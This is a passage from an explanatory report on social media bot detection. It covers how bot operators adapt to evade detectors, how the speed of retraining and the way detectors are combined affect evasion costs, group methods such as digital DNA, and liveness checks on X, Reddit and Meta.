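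Some types of bot did better than types that researchers usually consider more advanced, so a defender who tests only against the most sophisticated bots could miss a simpler change that works better.

### Secrecy and delayed enforcement

When a model is kept secret, operators have to learn about it by losing accounts, so the secrecy is worth roughly what those accounts cost. If an operator loses 50 accounts before finding a disguise that works, they lose $5 at ten cents per account, or $1,000 at $20 per account. After that, the operator can use the same disguise on every new bot.

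Secrecy also means that outside researchers can't check the detector's error rates, and that people who lose their accounts by mistake don't know what evidence to challenge. A platform could reduce both problems by publishing its error rates and the facets it uses while keeping the exact features, weights and thresholds private.

Delaying enforcement makes it harder for operators to learn from suspensions. If a platform suspends a bot within an hour of the operator changing something, the operator can guess what went wrong. If the platform collects flagged accounts for two weeks and suspends them together, the operator may have made a dozen changes by then and can't easily tell which one mattered. Delay slows this learning but doesn't stop it, because an operator with many accounts can still compare the accounts that survived with those that didn't.

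The bots keep operating in the meantime. In two weeks, Jo could make another 644 posts. A delay may be acceptable for fake followers, which do little harm in that time, but not for bots that steal money.

Such bots can reach many users when a platform is slow to remove them. For *TBTrackerX*, Akhtar, Masood and colleagues (2026) set up a decoy account on X and posted messages containing words such as "hacked" or the name of a cryptocurrency wallet. In March 2024, 2,647 bots replied, some with harmless offers of design work and others with scams. These bots had interacted with more than 84,000 users. By the end of December, nine months later, X had suspended between 57% and 67% of the malicious ones, depending on the type of campaign.

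This looks much worse than the 82% that X removed within four weeks in the 2025 experiment. X may have improved, but the two groups of bots also did different jobs. The scam bots varied the wording of their replies, posted in short bursts and went quiet after busy periods, all of which could have helped them last longer than accounts that sell engagement.

### Retraining faster than operators adapt

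Retraining works once the defender has examples of a new disguise. In *LOBO*, as few as 16 examples were enough to restore most of the recall on some botnets. Against an adaptive operator, the speed of each side matters as well. If a new method works for *b* days before the platform blocks it, and the operator then needs *d* days to find another, the bots get through for

*b* / (*b* + *d*)

of the time. With a month to block each method and four days to replace it, the bots would get through about 88% of the time. Cutting the month to one day would reduce that to 20%.

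The new training data needs fresh labels. If a platform assumes that every account the old model cleared belongs to a person, bots that evaded the old model will be labeled as human in the new data. The new model will then learn to treat their disguises as signs of a genuine account. Checking a random sample of cleared accounts by hand reduces this risk, although it takes a lot of work when bots are rare.

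A platform should also keep some older bots in the training data. A model retrained only on the latest disguise might stop detecting the previous one, and the operator could go back to it.

### X's campaign in July 2026

In July 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, gave an unusually public account of such a contest. He announced that X had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people automatically. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* followed his posts over the next day. He wrote that most of the accounts had been posting about artificial intelligence because their operators hoped to build an audience and get paid to promote AI companies.

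One spammer changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous method. Bier wrote that some spammers' techniques were so quick and creative that "it feels like they're sitting right next to us". Keeping the detector's details private evidently didn't stop spammers from finding new methods.

Bier said X took 12 to 18 hours to respond, and that such spam would have lasted for months at the old Twitter. Forty changes in six months is about one every four and a half days, so if X took 12 to 18 hours to block each method, the spammer was getting through about 11% to 16% of the time. The true share could be higher, because X may have been slower earlier in the year and may start counting only when it notices a new method. Still, fast blocking can sharply limit what a persistent spammer achieves, even if it never makes them stop.

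Bier claimed that 99.99% of spam on X is economically motivated. If that is roughly right, most spammers should leave once evasion costs more than the spam earns. The spammer with 40 methods was presumably still making money, or hoped to. Political campaigns don't need to make a profit, so the same costs may not discourage them.

It is hard to tell from the 42,000 removals how well the detector worked. Social Media Today reported that in April X was suspending 208 bot accounts a minute. At that rate, 42,000 suspensions would take less than three and a half hours. X did not say how many chatbot accounts remained or what share of the suspensions were mistakes. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) quoted one user who was still seeing many automated replies. Search Engine Journal quoted another who had received a spam notice by mistake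 and got the account back about 12 hours after asking for a review.

In October, X added another obstacle, a check of whether a person runs a suspect profile (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) describes it as a requirement for accounts that X has flagged. Wrongly flagging a person does less harm when they can pass a test instead of losing the account, so X could lower its threshold for flagging accounts and catch more bots.

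The check also changes the minimum-cost problem, because an operator can now pay either to keep a bot's score low or to get the flagged account through the test, and will choose whichever is cheaper. If disguising a profile costs $5 but passing the test costs 50 cents, making the profile detector harder to fool won't raise the cost of evasion. The test can confirm that a person was present during it, but software may still write the account's later posts. To find out how much the check helps, X would need to measure how many known bots pass it and how soon those accounts return to automated posting.

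## Deciding whether to add a second facet, and how to combine them

Adding a second facet can make a detector harder or easier to evade, depending on how the defender combines the two. Suppose a profile detector catches 88% of bots and wrongly flags 3% of people, while a text detector catches 68% of bots and wrongly flags 13% of people. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a bot that evades one is no more likely than any other bot to evade the other.

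Suppose the platform flags an account when either detector does. A bot escapes only if both detectors miss it, which happens 0.12 × 0.32 = 4% of the time, so recall is 96%. A person avoids being flagged only if both detectors classify them correctly, which happens 0.97 × 0.87 = 84% of the time, so the false positive rate is 16%. If the platform instead flags an account only when both detectors do, recall falls to 0.88 × 0.68 = 60% and the false positive rate to 0.03 × 0.13 = 0.4%.

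If operators make their bots' posts indistinguishable from people's, the text detector flags 13% of bots, the same percentage as for people. The table is based on the assumptions that this disguise costs $1 per bot, that an equally good profile disguise costs $5, and that 5% of accounts are bots.

| Rule | People wrongly flagged | Precision | Bots caught | Bots caught once text is disguised | Cost of a full disguise |
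|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 3% | 61% | 88% | 88% | $5 |
| Text only | 13% | 22% | 68% | 13% | $1 |
| Either flags | 16% | 24% | 96% | 90% | $6 |
| Both flag | 0.4% | 89% | 60% | 11% | $1 |

If either detector alone can flag a bot, the operator has to evade both. Requiring both to flag it better protects real users from being wrongly flagged, but the operator then only has to evade whichever detector is easier to fool.

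Once the text is disguised, requiring both detectors to flag an account also loses its high precision. Precision falls to 61%, the same as for the profile detector alone, because the text detector now flags a random 13% of the accounts that the profile detector flags.

The two detectors' errors are seldom independent. Someone who rarely posts gives both detectors little data, and both may misclassify a cyborg. If the text detector flagged 40% of the people whom the profile detector had wrongly flagged, instead of 13%, requiring both detectors to agree would wrongly flag 1.2% of people, three times as many as with 13%. A defender can measure this overlap on labelled accounts before choosing a rule.

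### What a trained combination does

A defender can also train a classifier on both kinds of evidence to learn how likely each pattern is to come from a bot. The two invented detectors produce four patterns.

| Profile detector | Text detector | Share of bots | Share of people | Chance that the account is a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | 59.8% | 0.4% | 89% |
| Flags | Clears | 28.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
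| Clears | Flags | 8.2% | 12.6% | 3% |
| Clears | Clears | 3.8% | 84.4% | 0.2% |

With a threshold of 50%, the classifier flags only accounts that both detectors flag. At 20%, it flags every account that the profile detector flags, because a text flag alone is not strong enough evidence to reach the threshold. At 2%, it flags any account that either detector flags.

A classifier that receives full scores instead of yes-or-no answers has more information. For example, it can flag an account with a slightly suspicious profile and extremely suspicious text. Katyal's combined forest improved slightly when given full scores.

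The threshold also determines which facet the operator has to disguise. At a 50% threshold, spending $1 on the text lowers the estimated chance that an account is a bot from 89% to 36%, so it passes. At 20%, that score is still too high, and the operator has to spend $5 on the profile. Under the previous section's cost formula, the operator changes whichever facet lowers the score most per dollar. A combination is therefore weak if it gives much of its weight to a facet that is cheap to change. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because it sets the weights by how well each signal separated bots from people in the past, regardless of what each costs to fake.

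Retraining on disguised bots would shift the weight towards the profile, so the defender would be paying to collect posts that hardly affect the score.

### Screening cheaply first

A tiered detector scores every account on a facet that is easy to collect, then gathers evidence that is harder to collect only for doubtful accounts. Suppose an outsider uses the invented profile detector to screen a million X accounts, 50,000 of which are bots. Its usual threshold catches 88% of bots and flags 3% of human accounts, while a lower threshold catches 95% and flags 10%. The two thresholds divide the accounts into three bands.

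| Profile score | Bots | People | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 44,000 | 28,500 | Flag |
| Doubtful | 3,500 | 66,500 | Collect 40 posts and run the text detector |
| Low | 2,500 | 855,000 | Clear |

At X's 2026 prices, the posts for the doubtful band cost $14,000, compared with $200,000 for all one million accounts. The band's posts also just fit under the monthly cap of 3 million. If the errors are independent, the text detector flags another 2,380 bots, raising recall to 93%, and another 8,645 people, raising the false positive rate to 3.9%. Only 22% of these additional flagged accounts are bots, so a mild response, such as a puzzle, is more justified than a suspension.

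The text detector cannot change the decision on accounts in the high band. If it could clear those accounts too, every bot would again need to evade only one detector, and disguising its text would usually be enough.

The low band is the main risk, because nobody looks at its 2,500 bots again. They have the most convincing profiles, and many may be bought or stolen accounts with large followings. Suppose each has 2,752 followers, the median for the X accounts that Beluri and colleagues found on sale, and each of the other 47,500 bots has 74, as in the ChatGPT botnet. The 5% of bots that the first stage misses would then have two-thirds of all the bots' followers.

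The first stage should be judged by how many bots it catches and by how much of all the bots' reach those accounts make up. Some events, such as a sudden change of name and bio, several user reports, or a post that spreads unusually far, should send an account to the second stage whatever its score.

### Bots that look normal one at a time

More facets help only if the bots differ from people on at least one of them. In *Social Bots: Human-Like by Means of Human Control?* (2017), Grimme, Preuss and colleagues created 30 Twitter bots for which people wrote the posts and software did the rest. The bots gained about 1,350 followers in eight days.

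The researchers then ran BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, on the 27 bots that had stayed active. BotOrNot drew on all three facets. The scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.60 and averaged 0.48. The common threshold of 0.5 would have caught 11 of the 27.

As a group, the bots scored significantly higher than random accounts. Their language and account details stood out, partly because the accounts were only days old, but their friendships, network and timing did not differ significantly from those of random German users. Grimme, Preuss and colleagues could detect the group difference only because they already knew which accounts belonged together. The experiment was small and short, but an operator with older accounts might have evaded detection even better.

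Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, found the same problem in bots that other people had built. A candidate for mayor of Rome in 2014 hired a marketing firm that used almost 1,000 automated accounts. Each had a stolen photograph, a full bio and thousands of mostly genuine followers, and posted a few quotations, songs or videos a day. But whenever the candidate posted a tweet, all the accounts retweeted it within minutes.

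The researchers also found bots promoting a mobile app and others advertising products on Amazon. Years later, the researchers checked which accounts still existed.

| Accounts | Still active | Suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 96.5% | 0.1% |
| The candidate's retweeters | 95.2% | 4.6% |
| App promoters | 96.1% | 3.8% |
| Amazon advertisers | 99.6% | 0% |
| Older bots that spread scam links | 1.0% | 99.0% |
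| Purchased fake followers | 25.4% | 73.5% |

The first three groups of bots survived about as well as genuine users. Twitter may have noticed some of these bots without suspending them. But human judges also missed most of the newer bots, even though at least three people judged each account and the majority decided. Combining judgments, whether from people or detectors, doesn't help when most of them are wrong in the same way.

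### Comparing accounts with one another

Cresci and colleagues argue for examining accounts in groups, because a large enough group of bots with a common goal will leave traces however well each one is disguised. One method, *digital DNA*, which some of them had developed earlier, encodes each account's actions as a string of letters and searches for long runs that many accounts share. Here are three invented accounts, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply.

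| Account | Actions in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | O O **R R P R R O** O |
| 2 | P **R R P R R O** P O |
| 3 | **R R P R R O** P P R |

All three accounts share a run of six actions, which alone means little. If each action is independent and equally likely to be any of the three types, two accounts with 200 actions each will share about 52 such runs by chance. The odds of them sharing a run of 20 actions would be about one in 100,000. Real people often repeat the same action many times in a row, which makes long matches more likely, so the method has to compare the group with genuine accounts.

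The table shows how this detector and four others performed on the retweeters and the Amazon advertisers, each mixed with an equal number of genuine accounts.

| Detector | Retweeters: recall | Retweeters: false positives | Advertisers: recall | Advertisers: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotOrNot, one account at a time | 21% | 8% | 95% | 2% |
| Yang, Harkreader and Gu's, one account at a time | 17% | 14% | 41% | 15% |
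| Clustering, mostly on text | 36% | 30% | 31% | 35% |
| Clustering on links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | 94% | 6% | 94% | 9% |
| Digital DNA | 97% | 2% | 86% | 0% |

The detector that Yang, Harkreader and Gu designed to withstand evasion missed most of these bots. Clustering helped only when it used the right evidence. However, BotOrNot caught more of the advertisers than digital DNA did, so some bots that remain on the platform still look suspicious when examined individually.

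The test favoured the group methods in two ways. Cresci and colleagues had labelled the bots by looking for similar behaviour across accounts, which is also how digital DNA detects bots. The genuine accounts were random users with nothing in common. A harder test would have used real supporters of the candidate, some of whom presumably retweeted him often. About half the accounts that retweeted him weren't confirmed as bots, and a defender would have to avoid flagging those people.

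Group detection also costs more. Digital DNA needs each account's history, and collecting 200 posts from each of 1,000 retweeters would cost $1,000 on X. Comparing every pair of accounts on a platform is impractical, so the defender usually has to start from a suspicious group, such as one politician's retweeters.

A cheaper group check needs only profiles. It compares the distribution of creation dates or follower counts in a group with the distribution among ordinary accounts, using the Kullback–Leibler distance

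D = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the share of the group in each range and *q* the ordinary share. Suppose ordinary accounts divide evenly among four age ranges, but 70% of Jo Harbour's followers are in the newest and 10% in each of the others. The distance is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.25) + 3 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.45, while a group with the ordinary mix would score zero. Looking up all 212 followers costs $2.12. The result shows that the group is unusual but can't identify the bots in it, and a residents' association whose members all joined when the port deal was announced would get a high score too.

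Operators can make their bots act less alike, but this makes the bots less effective when their purpose depends on acting together. The Rome bots were useful because they all retweeted promptly, and spreading the retweets over several days would have weakened the boost. Operators who need less synchrony can hide their bots more easily, and small groups of bots leave less evidence.

Bots that use language models may also share fewer patterns. In tests by Wang and colleagues, UnDBot, which looks for communities without using labels, was right 52% of the time on the ChatGPT botnet and 50% on simulated bots, calling almost every account a bot. A detector based on digital DNA was right 82% of the time on the ChatGPT botnet and 53% on the simulated bots. The simulated bots may behave differently from a real campaign, but the results suggest that group methods may not work on every new botnet.

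### A combined detector from 2026

Wang and colleagues' own *TRACE-Bot*, published in April 2026, combines three inputs:

- the profile, including its text and its counts
- the order of the account's original posts, reposts and replies, with a measure of how repetitive that order is
- scores from two detectors of machine-written text, summarised over all the account's posts

GPT-2, an early language model, processes the profile text, a small neural network processes the numbers, and a final network combines their outputs. The system doesn't use the follow graph, and the posts' wording affects the result only through the two text detectors' scores.

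To see what each input contributed, the researchers tested versions with some of the inputs removed. The table gives their accuracy.

| Inputs | ChatGPT botnet | Simulated bots |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Without the profile | 92.8% | 78.3% |
| Without the order of posts | 97.4% | 94.2% |
| Without the text scores | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Order of posts only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
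| Text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

The profile accounted for nearly all of the performance. On the ChatGPT botnet, adding the text scores to the other two inputs corrected two errors among 456 test accounts, and on the simulated bots it made the result slightly worse. TRACE-Bot also beat the best rival on the ChatGPT botnet by just two accounts. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that combining the inputs makes detection reliable.

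Combining inputs may provide a backup if operators improve their bots' profiles, though this test couldn't measure that. The version trained without the profile still reached 92.8% on the ChatGPT botnet. But the full system has learned to rely on the profile, and might do much worse on bots with convincing profiles.

When bots are rare, genuine accounts can make up a large share of those that even an accurate detector flags. The full system's precision and recall on the ChatGPT botnet imply that it wrongly flagged four of 228 genuine accounts, or 1.8%. If 5% of accounts were bots, about a quarter of the accounts it flagged would be genuine. The system also hasn't been tested outside English-language Twitter data.

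### Asking for proof

A platform can ask the user of a doubtful account to prove that a person is there, instead of collecting more evidence about the account. *Liveness detection* checks whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person at the sensor rather than to something like a photograph (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining liveness detection*). According to Hutchinson, X's check of October 2026 uses a selfie video, Face ID or Touch ID. X planned to add an option to wave a hand in front of the camera.

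Reddit announced a similar system in March 2026. It is a tiered detector whose second stage asks the user to prove they are human. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit looks for signs of automated posting and asks for proof only in "rare" cases. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail.

In the screening example, the platform would ask 28,500 people with high-scoring profiles for proof. If 2% of them couldn't or wouldn't provide it, 570 would lose access instead of all 28,500. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* says its own check usually takes a minute when the user's face matches their profile photos. At a minute each, the checks would take the 28,500 people 475 hours in total.

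The burden is heavier, though, for people who lack a suitable device or have a disability that makes the test difficult, and people who post anonymously for their safety may not want to send a video of their face. Meta users who decline facial recognition may have to wait for a manual review or confirm their identity another way. Reddit says it prefers outside services that don't tell Reddit who a user is and don't learn the user's Reddit username, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*.

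Mistakes are common enough to make these harms worth considering. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that automated moderation has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that appeals often go to another automated system. X says it removed more than 1.7 million bot accounts between January and early September 2026, but Ngugi (2026) reports in *X Is Fighting an AI Bot Problem* that the crackdown also caught genuine users. In one case, X hid 34 of the 59 replies to a post by the investor Paul Graham as possible spam. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said 95% of the hidden replies came from bots using language models, which would leave about two from people.

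Proof that a person is present also doesn't rule out that the account is a bot. The people who wrote posts for the bots that Grimme, Preuss and colleagues ran could have passed a liveness check. One person might pass it for many accounts unless the platform compares faces, which would mean keeping more sensitive data about everyone who takes the check.

A platform can also offer verification as a benefit. In July 2026 Meta introduced a Facebook badge for people who verify themselves with a selfie (Smith, 2026, *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans*). A missing badge would be weak evidence of a bot, since many people won't bother to get one.

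### When one facet is enough

Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate shows whether a second facet is worth its cost. For example, if a profile detector catches 88% of bots while flagging 3% of people, and a combined detector catches 89% at the same 3%, the combined detector catches 500 more bots out of 50,000. If the posts cost $200,000, each extra bot costs $400. The answer can differ between detectors even on the same data. On TwiBot-22, removing the links hurt one graph neural network's performance badly but barely affected another's.

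The comparison should be repeated with bots that have disguised their profiles. If the profile detector catches 35% of these and the combined detector catches 60%, adding the same posts catches 12,500 more bots at $16 each. A second facet that looks useless in an ordinary test may therefore be worth buying when bot operators adapt to evade detection.

One facet is enough if the extra bots aren't worth the price in either test. This is most likely in four situations:

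- **The bots can no longer adapt.** A researcher studying archived accounts has to catch only the disguises that were already in use when the data was collected.
- **The bots' job exposes the facet.** A network detector may be enough for fake followers that mostly follow one another.
- **Disguising the facet costs more than a bot earns.** This is likelier for spammers than for governments.
- **A mistake does little harm.** A profile detector may be good enough to choose which accounts get a puzzle, provided that someone has measured its false positive rate on the platform's ordinary users.
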